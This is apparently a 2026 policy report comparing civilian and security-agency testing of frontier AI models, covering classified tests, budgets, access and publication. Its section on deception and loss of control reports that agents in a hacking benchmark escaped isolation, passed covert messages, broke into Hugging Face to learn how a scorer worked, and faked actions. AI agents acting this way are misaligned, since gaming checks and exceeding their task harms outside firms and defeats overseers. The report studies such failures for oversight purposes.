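The Office can handle its first big test without secret intelligence, because the companies disclosed the incidents themselves. AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by mid-October the Commission had asked both companies how they test and contain their models. On 6 December it was still assessing their replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies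 as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that formal investigations could open as early as this month. They would concern agents that hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and three other firms.

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers the experiment that broke into other people's computers. Some argue that the Act's research exemption puts this kind of testing outside the Commission's authority. If they are right, the Commission has strong powers over a model once it is on sale but much weaker ones during pre-deployment testing. The Commission could reply that the exemption should not protect an experiment like this one.

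The case also shows how the Office's work differs from UK AISI's. So far it has apparently asked the companies for explanations, as most regulators do at first, and nothing suggests that it has attacked either company's models itself. A regulator can get answers from a reluctant company, but it may get less candid ones from a company that would have helped willingly, because engineers who expect a fine may let their lawyers answer. OpenAI, by contrast, let UK AISI's team probe unfinished safeguards.

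The United States would not need the EU's method to gain access to models, since the main developers are already under American law. But Congress would have to pass something like the AI Act before the US could impose similar fines, since the EU can fine developers only because its legislators wrote that power into law.

### Japan and China

Less is clear about testing in Asia. Japan's AI safety institute, set up in 2024, is also civilian, since it is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) lists Japan among the early members of an international network of testing bodies. The others included Singapore, South Korea, Canada, Australia and the EU's AI Office.

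China had promised in a Communist Party document to establish its own testing institute. In 2024 Belfield saw several candidates, among them the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. China's 2023 rules on generative AI also require a security assessment for public services that could influence public opinion. Those rules mostly control the content those services produce, so they are a poor guide to who would test whether a Chinese model could help with cyberattacks or weapons.

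### Sharing results with allies

The network that Belfield described is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI shares good practice through the network and through agreements with individual countries, according to DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks* (2026). Under an agreement signed in May, the British and Australian institutes will track how frontier models could help both attackers and defenders, according to ADS's *UK and Australia pact to address fast-moving AI security risks* (2026).

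Good practice is the easiest thing to share. A British tester can explain to an Australian one how to measure a model's hacking skills without sending the model or the results. Results are more sensitive, though CAISI and UK AISI jointly published theirs on Kimi K3. Access to an unreleased American model is the hardest to share, as the events of September showed.

The NSA's long-standing ties with allied agencies give supporters of an NSA-led process a good reply to the claim that allies find it easier to work with civilians. The NSA and GCHQ have exchanged intelligence under a formal agreement since 1946, and Canada, Australia and New Zealand later joined what is now known as the Five Eyes. The NSA could send GCHQ a classified finding about an American model through existing channels, and GCHQ could pass it to UK AISI staff with the right clearances. For Britain and Australia, this might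 even work better than an exchange between two small civilian offices.

It would do much less for governments outside the Five Eyes, including Japan, South Korea, Singapore and every member of the EU. The United States can share secrets with them, but it would have to arrange this separately with each government. Even a British official who received a classified result would need American permission to share it with a hospital. If the most important American findings stay classified, the AI Office and most of the network's members will have to test the released models themselves.

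## Which tests need classified information

Defence and intelligence agencies have the strongest claim to run tests that cannot be done properly without classified information. Whether a test needs it depends on the danger being tested for. A tester needs classified information to judge reliably whether a model's instructions for a nuclear weapon would work, but not to find out whether the model discriminates against job applicants.

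| Risk | What open sources allow | What secrets add | Who holds the secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Tests on known flaws, current software and practice networks | Unpatched flaws, foreign hackers' latest methods, details of military networks | Mainly the NSA and the armed forces |
| Nuclear weapons | Tests of general physics and of whether a model refuses | Whether a dangerous-looking answer is correct | The Energy Department and its laboratories |
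| Biological and chemical weapons | Tests of knowledge and planning, and trials of how much a model helps people | Lessons from old weapons programmes, intelligence on current ones | Defence and intelligence agencies |
| Deception and loss of control | Nearly everything, if the developer opens its records | How a model behaves inside classified systems | The agencies that run those systems |
| Harms to consumers and rights | Nearly everything, if companies share data | How security agencies use AI on the public | Those agencies |

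### Cyberattack

Researchers can build demanding hacking tests from public information. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a benchmark created partly by staff of the security company depthfirst, has 430 tasks based on software vulnerabilities. Each has three phases: analysing the weakness, writing a short program to prove it is real, and writing a working attack. Answers are scored by how much they reduce the work left for an attacker. The researchers found that current models are not sensitive enough to the difference between low-risk and high-risk requests.

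Public tests quickly become too easy, though. According to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said his company's AI agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, with extra training and help from human experts. Slater sells AI red-teaming, so he has a reason to criticize free alternatives, but his suggestions are sensible. He wants longer attacks in copies of real networks, with a measure of the effort and money each one takes.

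Testers don't need classified information to build a realistic network. A hospital, for example, could let them copy its network under an ordinary confidentiality agreement. They also don't need a secret list of flaws, because they can ask a model to break into a copy of up-to-date software and see whether it succeeds.

A failure is harder to interpret. If the model finds no flaw in a piece of software, a civilian tester may not know whether there was one to find. If the NSA had already found one, it would know that the model had missed it, which is another good reason to have the NSA write some of the hardest tasks. A civilian centre could still run most of the others.

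### Nuclear weapons

Testers cannot check a bomb design by trying it out, so they need an expert who already knows the right answer. American law restricts who that expert can be.

Most information becomes classified only when an official decides it should be. But Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, certain information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it. This applies even to a student who works it out alone from library books. Passing it on can be a crime if the person intends to injure the United States or has reason to believe someone will use it to do so.

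In 1979 the government used the act against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had put the article together from public information and interviews. The government argued that the article was dangerous because it brought certain ideas together for the first time, and a judge temporarily blocked publication. The government dropped the case later that year after others published similar material, so no higher court ruled on the question.

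Zhang and Henderson think a court could treat a chatbot's answer like Morland's article, and might even treat an open model's weights as secret if people could extract the information from them. No court has yet had to decide this, but the possibility complicates testing for developers. To find out whether its model reveals nuclear secrets, a developer has to try to get the model to produce them. Its staff may be unable to tell whether the answer is correct, and if it is, they may not be legally allowed to keep it.

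Anthropic dealt with this by going to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. The NNSA began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). It tested the model in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model.

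After a year of these tests, the two sides started to build a safeguard. Anthropic describes how they did it:

1. The NNSA wrote a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that let it share the contents with Anthropic's team.
2. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations as they happen, much as a spam filter labels email.
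3. Starting from examples the NNSA supplied, Anthropic generated artificial conversations, some worrying and some harmless, and ran the classifier on them. It used more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.
4. The NNSA checked the labels, Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the process.

The NNSA could keep its secrets, and Anthropic did not have to hand over its users' conversations. In preliminary tests, the classifier flagged 94.8% of the worrying conversations and none of the harmless ones, and 96.2% of its labels were correct overall.

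These results are good but less conclusive than they look. Together they imply that a little under three-quarters of the test conversations were worrying. If there were about 300 conversations, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 50 would have had about a one-in-five chance of flagging none of the 80. Nearly all real conversations are harmless, so that error rate would produce many false alarms.

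When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier wrongly flagged people who were only discussing the news. Anthropic found that it could correct these mistakes by reviewing several flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught dangerous prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know it was running.

Anthropic has published figures for the classifier, but not for how much the models knew about making a weapon, which the NNSA's staff spent a year trying to find out. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, calls the project "security theater". She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never saw nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. Morland's article gives reason to doubt this, because he got uncomfortably close to a secret without being given one. But he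 was a determined writer who interviewed experts, and only people who have seen the NNSA's findings can say whether Claude could do the same.

A developer can also employ people with security clearances. OpenAI planned for researchers with clearances to advise on AI safety as part of its work with the national laboratories on nuclear security.

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case for classified testing, but they do not strengthen the argument for having the NSA do it, because the civilian Energy Department holds the classified knowledge. The department had been testing models for two years before Order 14409.

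### Biological and chemical weapons

Most of the relevant biology and chemistry is in journals and textbooks, and no law automatically classifies new findings in either field. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) considers whether the government could classify AI research the way it classifies nuclear research. It concludes that courts would presume this unconstitutional unless the government could show a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety. A law that made new biology research secret would probably face the same objection.

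Developers already do a lot of testing in this area with outside specialists. For its model Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used panels of experts and tests from organisations such as SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and published many of the results. The model scored 0.58 on a test of practical virology, where human experts averaged 0.221. On two long planning tasks it scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable.

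Anthropic treats the model as possibly able to significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known type of weapon. It decided that the model could not replace the few specialists a team would need to develop a new type. Two expert chemists thought the model was about as helpful as a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero out of four for usefulness.

More experts or experiments might settle that disagreement, but classified information would not. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024), which designs nuclear weapons, announced a study with OpenAI of the biological risks of AI. A weapons laboratory can be useful here because it has biologists and facilities, whether or not their work is classified.

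Some classified information would still help testers. A method that looks good on paper may have failed in an old weapons programme, and a cleared adviser might know that. Intelligence agencies may also know which groups are looking for a weapon and where they are stuck, which would help testers choose what to test. The NNSA's list of signs suggests a way to pass on such advice without revealing the details.

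### Deception and loss of human control

Testers in this area want to know whether a model hides what it is doing, avoids supervision or pursues aims its developer did not intend. To find out, they need to see what the model did and, if possible, the reasoning it wrote while doing it. They rarely need to know anything about foreign enemies.

The best public example is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an inquiry into the July break-in at Hugging Face. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They studied more than 70,000 messages and files that AI agents had posted, and about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning.

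The trouble began with ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark that OpenAI was running with tens of thousands of agents. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but some found they could leave messages for each other in a shared system for installing software. About 1,200 agents ended up doing this.

Within hours they had worked out how to generate the "flag", the data meant to prove they had completed a task. They could have submitted it and passed. But they had concluded from the public paper about ExploitGym that the automatic scorer would check how they got the flag, which OpenAI had apparently not set it up to do.

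The agents then worked hard to deceive a check that did not exist. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Their written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. Agents had faked actions in at least 96 of the records.

Nobody needed a security clearance for METR to find and publish all this, but OpenAI's own secrecy limited the work. The company set the dates and agreed the seven questions in advance. The effectiveness of its safeguards and how the agents' behaviour had arisen in training were out of scope, and METR could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30 snippets, compared with more than 100 in a private version for OpenAI.

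METR took no payment, though it accepted roughly $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. It also disclosed that it did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of its decisions about the text. The inquiry is strong evidence that outsiders can study failures of control without classified information. But a government body with a right to see the company's records could have asked harder questions and published the answers.

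METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. METR wants companies to log incidents and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations.

Security agencies need to do some of this testing themselves. Apollo Research's *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) warns that a deceptive model in an intelligence agency could misrepresent facts to staff or leak confidential data. Apollo, which tests models for such behaviour, wants defence and intelligence agencies to check for it before they rely on a model. The agencies would start with low-stakes work on unclassified information and gradually move to more sensitive work. An outsider without a clearance could help with the early stages but not the last ones.

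### Harms to consumers and rights

A civilian body could test, without classified computers, whether a model treats job applicants or borrowers unfairly. The evaluator needs examples of real or realistic decisions. Employers and banks hold most of that information, and privacy law and contracts are the main obstacles to getting it. The Congressional Research Service mentions a bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, that would require evaluations of certain AI models before deployment.

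The exception is AI that security agencies use on the public, for example to decide whom to investigate. An inspector would need a security clearance to examine such a system properly, and should probably not work for the agency that uses it.

### Why keep a benchmark secret?

People who say a benchmark has to be secret may be worried about developers, attackers, or what the questions would reveal. These worries call for different kinds of secrecy.

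A developer can spoil a test by training its model on the questions. Testers can prevent this by keeping the questions private, as Scale does with DualChem. In July 2026, NIST launched a programme that keeps test data private without classifying it, according to Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026). Data owners contribute unpublished datasets and developers submit their models, which NIST tests in an isolated environment. The first tasks involve images from quantum science, genomics and public safety.

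The ExploitGym agents show that testers may also have to hide the scoring method from the model. But whoever hides it should have other people check the test. METR's account shows that OpenAI accidentally gave agents impossible tasks. A classified benchmark could contain the same kind of mistake, and fewer people could spot it.

Ordinary confidentiality is often enough to keep attackers from learning dangerous methods. Companies cannot classify information, but they routinely keep such material private. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is a public version of an internal document that omits information that could help attackers. In its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta combined public and private tests for dangerous biological abilities.

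Classification, which has much stricter rules than a company's confidentiality agreement, makes more sense when the dangerous material comes from the government and a leak would do lasting damage. A software flaw should not stay secret for long, though. The software's maker needs to know about the flaw to fix it, and there is much less to hide once users have installed the fix. Executive Order 13526 already requires officials to set a date or event for declassification, and they could choose the release of the fix.

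The best reason to classify a test is that it would reveal what the government knows. Suppose the NSA has discovered how a foreign intelligence service gets into power companies, and writes a task that copies the method. If the service saw the task, it would learn that the Americans knew about the method and could switch to another. Even a list of test topics might reveal something if half of them concerned one make of equipment.

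This justifies classifying particular tasks and some results. It is a weaker reason to classify the threshold for a covered frontier model, which Liu complains in the paper for the Federation of American Scientists has no public definition. Anthropic describes its own thresholds for biological and chemical weapons in plain language, and gives cut-off scores for several tests, without revealing how to make the weapons. The NSA could similarly announce that a model qualifies if it can, for example, break into a well-defended company network without human help. An enemy would learn very little about American defences from such a description, though it might learn something from an exact score.

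### Does a security-led tester neglect other risks?

Order 14409 covers only cyber abilities. The Congressional Research Service sees it as part of an apparent shift from AI safety, such as giving models human values, towards security, such as protecting AI from cyberattacks.

The events of July show what this can miss. The White House finished its testing framework weeks after rogue agents had broken into companies' systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). A test of hacking ability might have shown that OpenAI's agents could break into Hugging Face, but not necessarily that they would do so without being asked.

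Security agencies do have an interest in such behaviour, because they use these models themselves and NSPM-11 requires them to make sure that any AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". They might be quite good at testing for deception if the president asked them to. But an agency choosing a model for its own use mainly wants to know whether the model will obey its staff, while the public also needs to know what the model will do for everybody else.

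Civilian testers can have narrow mandates too. UK AISI is civilian, and ministers decided it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The scope of a test seems to depend more on what politicians ask for than on which department runs it, so a wider mandate could correct much of the order's narrowness.

Testing by the NSA would work better for some risks than for others. It would be a mistake to have the agency test for unfair hiring or lending, because it has little relevant experience and people who think a model has treated them unfairly need evidence they can see. Even for weapons, broadening the NSA's instructions would not give it the biologists it needs. The president could instead have the energy secretary, who has no role in section 3 of the order, lead the nuclear tests and share responsibility for the biological ones. The Energy Department's laboratories already have people who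 do this work.

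## Staff, money and access to models

An agency that knows what to test for still needs to hire testers and get access to the models. The American agencies differ a great deal in their ability to do both, and the figures for the NSA are mostly secret.

### CAISI's budget and the cost of a larger centre

Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, also counts a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal technology fund, which brings the total for 2026 to about $15 million. The loan covered a period that ended on 30 September, so the centre may now have only the $10 million. The White House asked Congress for $27 million for 2027, partly to test new models faster and study Chinese ones, but it drew up that request before Anthropic announced Mythos.

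These sums are small even for NIST. CAISI's appropriation is about 1.2% of this year's budget for NIST's laboratory programmes, which a March presentation put at $843.9 million (NIST, 2026). The Institute for Progress points out that NIST's leaders have discretion over roughly 70% of their main research account, so they could move money from it to CAISI without waiting for Congress.

The Federation of American Scientists estimates that CAISI+, its proposed larger centre, would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. The annual running cost would be $52–140 million more than the $15 million of 2026. The set-up cost alone equals 15 to 27 years of CAISI's appropriation. The Federation wants Congress to authorise the centre for five years at first, which would cost $490 million to $1.05 billion including set-up. At $10 million a year, CAISI would cost $50 million over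 the same period.

The Institute for Progress estimated the cost of the jobs that the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gives CAISI. A centre that did all of them would need at least $84 million a year. A minimal version, with basic tests and little contact with industry, would need $26 million, close to what the White House requested.

The two estimates overlap but cover different things. The Federation's plan includes a facility that could protect model weights from a hostile state. The Institute budgets only 8% of its staff and overhead costs for computing, or about $6 million a year, so its $84 million would probably not pay for such a facility.

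Both organisations want a bigger CAISI, and neither estimate comes from a government budget office, but UK AISI's budget provides a rough check. ABC News reported that CAISI's $10 million was about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, and Transformer reported that UK AISI's funding was almost six times CAISI's $15 million. Those ratios imply that Britain spends $80–90 million a year, so $84 million is reasonable for a centre of that kind.

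| | Annual funding | Technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, 2026 | $10 million, plus about $5 million from the loan | Unclear, probably a few dozen |
| White House request for 2027 | $27 million | Not stated |
| Institute for Progress, full version | $84 million | About 150, judging by its pay figures |
| CAISI+ | $67–155 million, after set-up costs | 80–150 |
| UK AISI | Roughly $80–90 million | More than 100 |
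| NSA's AI Security Center | Not public | Not public |

Few people in Washington openly oppose giving CAISI more money. In July, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the House Science Committee that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Obernolte, the House bill's sponsor, replied that CAISI would probably need close to $100 million a year. But he had conceded in June that nobody could yet know exactly how much it needed, Roll Call reported.

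### The NSA and the national laboratories

The NSA's budget and workforce size are classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether its AI Security Center has 20 people testing models or 500, or how much computing power they have. The NSA already has cleared staff, approved computers and experienced hackers, which CAISI would have to pay for or borrow. The NSA could probably outspend CAISI if its leaders wanted to, but it is not known whether they have chosen to.

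More information is public about the national laboratories. The Federation's memo puts the running costs of the computing centre at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee at about $200–300 million a year, at least 20 times CAISI's appropriation. But scientists in many fields share those machines, and the figure does not show how many people at the laboratories know how to test a frontier model. CAISI would mainly gain secure computers and weapons experts from the laboratories, and would still need its own staff to get the best performance out of a model.

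### Hiring and keeping testers

The Institute for Progress bases its estimate on a salary of $195,200, the top of the general federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. With overheads, each employee costs about $350,000. At that rate, $15 million would pay for 43 people, with nothing left for computing or outside contractors. Senior researchers would expect a higher salary than this. NIST has special authority to pay more, but the House bill would limit CAISI to 15 experts paid this way.

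Kratsios told the committee that the people CAISI needs could easily earn more at a private company. He would like to recruit them for limited "tours of duty" in government. This could work well for unclassified tests, which a new employee can start almost immediately, but less well for classified ones. If a clearance took six months, someone who came for two years would spend a quarter of that time unable to see the classified material.

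Citizenship rules limit hiring at both CAISI and the NSA. NSA staff need security clearances, which normally require citizenship, and most permanent federal jobs, including those at NIST, are also reserved for citizens. CAISI can partly avoid this limit by working with people outside government, as it did when Scale AI wrote the DualChem chemistry questions. The NSA can do the same only with companies whose staff have clearances, or for work that reveals nothing classified.

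Hiring also takes a long time, even with funding. In June, CISA planned to fill 329 essential jobs and expected to make about 180 tentative offers by the end of the month, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA sees leadership shakeup after infrastructure security chief moves to ONCD* (2026). In late November, about 400 candidates were still going through hiring or clearance, and CISA planned to hire at least 600 more people, according to Sabin's *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* (2026). Neither article gives a separate count of candidates waiting for a clearance.

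### Departures in 2026

The White House removed Collin Burns as director of CAISI in April, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026). The head of NIST has been acting director since. ABC News reported other departures but gave no number, so it is hard to judge how much technical skill the centre has lost.

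The White House's cyber office has had similar trouble. By June it had lost its head of policy, Thomas Lind, and a deputy policy official, Alexandra Seymour. Unnamed sources told Nextgov/FCW that morale had fallen seriously, partly because of how the office had handled AI. Cairncross, the office's director, left in November. Stephen Miller, a senior aide to the president, had reportedly argued that Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job, according to Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*. Matishak named Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, as the acting replacement. Four days later Sabin reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, was doing the job until the Senate could confirm Davies.

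Clayton's own agency, where Cairncross had wanted to put a new testing centre, has also shrunk. It lost about 200 people between 1 June and late July, leaving it at a little more than half the size it was when Trump returned to office, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* (2026).

CISA was short of people and influence when the first models with advanced hacking abilities arrived. A source told Axios that the agency was "down resources" and lacked leadership (*Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, 2026). The Institute for Progress says CISA still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release to selected organisations. Instability is therefore a problem for both civilian and intelligence agencies, although nobody outside the NSA can check whether its testers have been leaving too.

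### NIST's new evaluation platform

NIST has testers outside CAISI. Its Technology Test and Evaluation Division runs the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), the platform for private test data that NIST launched in July. The NIST (2026) road map describes common data, metrics and scoring, so developers can compare their models with others. Taking part is voluntary and open to anyone who accepts the rules.

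The platform does not yet measure dangerous capabilities, since its first three tasks all involve analysing images. NIST plans to add other tasks, according to its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*.

CAISI could use the same method to test for dangerous abilities. An owner of sensitive chemistry data, for example, could let NIST test models on it without giving the data to every developer. But the model would have to be inside the sealed environment too, and the developer of a closed frontier model would take a serious risk by handing over the weights. Until someone builds a facility as secure as the one proposed for CAISI+, the platform will probably suit smaller or open-weight models better than the ones that worry the White House most.

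### What voluntary access provides

A developer that volunteers a model can give an evaluator generous access. In June 2026 the non-profit evaluator METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). OpenAI supplied the final version and one without guardrails, let METR see the model's raw written reasoning, and updated its answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR used the models through OpenAI's service, so it never held the weights. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about its findings.

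Under a voluntary agreement, the developer also decides when the test begins, which version the tester gets and whether there will be another test. A government tester might accept these limits because its legal alternatives are poor. In *Kicking the Tires* (2026), Ball and Frazier looked for a law that would let the president require testing. Their best candidate was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government put its own orders first, subsidise essential production and collect information from industry. President Biden relied on it for AI testing rules in 2023.

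Ball and Frazier doubt that the power to collect information easily extends to making a company hand over a model. It has mostly let officials inspect a company's books, records and property, usually to find weak points in supply chains. They dismiss two other laws more quickly and conclude that developers would probably agree to a test anyway, because no company wants to be blamed for a wave of cyberattacks after avoiding a test.

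The administration can still put pressure on a developer. Within weeks of Ball and Frazier's article, the administration used export controls to restrict Anthropic's most capable models. The government may currently find it easier to block a model than to examine one, which gives developers another reason to cooperate with whichever agency the White House prefers.

### Testing within 30 days

Ball and Frazier suggested a test of two or three weeks, and Order 14409 allows up to 30 days. How much testers can do in that time depends largely on what they have ready when the model arrives.

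Running existing tests should be feasible. UK AISI found that Mythos could carry out a 32-step attack on a practice corporate network with some reliability, a job that would take a person about 20 hours. A team that already has the network can run many attempts at once. Interpreting the results takes longer. The Institute for Progress describes testers trying different tools and set-ups to get a model's best performance, then reading hundreds of pages of its reasoning to check whether it failed because of a badly written question. METR found that its main measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR handled some of the model's runs.

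Finding and fixing weak safeguards is harder to fit into a month. UK AISI and OpenAI met about once a week during the ChatGPT Agent work, so a month would have allowed only about four rounds of attack and repair. A proper trial of whether a model helps novices would be harder still, because the testers have to recruit people, train them on the rules and give them time to do the task with and without the model.

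Thirty days is usually too short to build a new kind of test. The Institute for Progress considers testing for hidden backdoors an open research problem, and expects most of CAISI's early technical work to go into writing tests that CAISI can reuse for years. A permanent staff therefore matters more than another week or two of access. The NSA has an advantage if it has kept a team writing tests between releases, but it has the extra step of moving the model onto approved computers before it can use classified tasks.

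### What private evaluators can see and publish

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave some private evaluators deeper access than any American agency is publicly known to have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would have access similar to that of Anthropic's employees. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic cannot veto their reports. Anthropic can, however, remove confidential information from them. Anthropic compared the team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but banks cannot edit those examiners' reports.

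The first test of this arrangement came within three weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, which no test of a finished model could measure. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

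METR had negotiated the right to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing. They still have to take much of the assessment on trust, especially as METR thought a lot of the redacted evidence was open to more than one interpretation.

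OpenAI chose more evaluators and gave each a defined job. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, it announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. This is a clear improvement for METR, because in June OpenAI had to approve the whole post about GPT-5.6 Sol.

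Anthropic's other evaluators, including the consultancy Accenture and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, have less access and narrower publication rights than METR. Each company still chooses its own evaluators. But the agreements give CAISI and the NSA a useful precedent, because a developer that can let six outsiders look at its internal research for months could presumably do the same for six government employees.

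### Do developers trust civilians more?

Supporters of CAISI often say that developers trust it more than they would trust the NSA. Developers do cooperate with CAISI. They have agreements with it and supply it with models that have reduced safeguards.

The evidence that developers prefer CAISI to a security agency is much weaker. The Federation praises CAISI's standing with industry but does not compare it with the NSA's. The agreements do not establish a preference either, because CAISI was the government's official contact for testing when most of the companies signed. Stronger evidence would be a developer giving CAISI something it had refused to give the NSA, but there is no known public example.

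Some evidence points the other way, such as Anthropic's classified work with the Energy Department's nuclear weapons specialists and the NSA's use of Mythos. Leaks are also a concern at civilian agencies, not just military ones. Ball and Frazier warn that developers might stop cooperating if CISA, a civilian agency, was careless with what it learned about their models.

Developers seem to care at least as much about the terms of a test as about the kind of agency that runs it. They have been most open with testers who keep developers' secrets and cannot stop a release, whether at NIST, a nuclear weapons agency or a non-profit. The NSA could offer similar terms.

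## What is published and what secrecy costs

A tester who keeps developers' secrets can learn a lot, but hospitals, software companies and researchers benefit only from published information. CAISI published a small part of its work before June 2026. Since then, it has continued to publish reports on Chinese models, while the White House has refused to release its rules for testing American ones.

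### CAISI's published evaluations

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and some accounts assume that it published them all. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), for example, refers to "more than 40 model evaluations that served as a shared public baseline". The centre had in fact published at least five:

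- an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tested with Britain (November 2024)
- OpenAI's o1, also tested with Britain (December 2024)
- several models from DeepSeek (September 2025)
- Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (late 2025)
- DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026)

The public had therefore seen about one evaluation in eight. The two reports on American models date from the Biden administration. In the year after Lutnick renamed the centre, it seems to have published evaluations only of Chinese models, with American models included for comparison.

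The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro came out less than six weeks before the halt. CAISI ran the open-weight model on cloud computers. It first reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a set of difficult science questions to check that it had set the model up properly. It then ran nine benchmarks in five subjects: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI had committed to these benchmarks beforehand, so it could not drop one because of its result.

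| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language, not public) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, partly private set) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32%, estimated from a sample | 46% | 71% |
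| Overall score | 800 | 999 | 1260 |

DeepSeek's model nearly matched the American ones on two well-known public tests. It fell well behind on the hacking challenges and on the two tests whose questions were unlikely to be in its training data.

CAISI calculated the overall score with a method examiners use to compare students who answer questions of different difficulty. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The model's chance of solving the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ converts any number into a probability. If ability and difficulty are equal, the chance is one half. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead gives it about 14 times the odds, so it would solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance of solving.

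CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's model was about eight months behind the best American ones. On the tests DeepSeek chose, the gap had looked like about two months. A company deciding whether to buy the model could use that correction, and could also learn that the model was cheaper to run than a comparable American one on five of seven benchmarks.

Outsiders could also dispute the result. CAISI weighted the five subjects equally, which might not suit a bank worried mainly about hacking. It also disclosed that its scores for repairing software tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its instructions, tools and limits on how much text the model could process. A critic could use that disclosure to argue that eight months is too long.

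### The halt and what followed

On 9 June *The Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reports on models while agencies carried out Order 14409. Cairncross was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The instruction came amid growing concern that people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies. Three weeks later, Senator Budd asked in a letter for publication to resume.

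Concern about Mythos is a better reason for secrecy about unreleased American models than about Chinese models that anyone can download. But CAISI was already not publishing its tests of unreleased American models, so the halt mainly threatened its reports on Chinese models, which were the least likely to reveal secrets.

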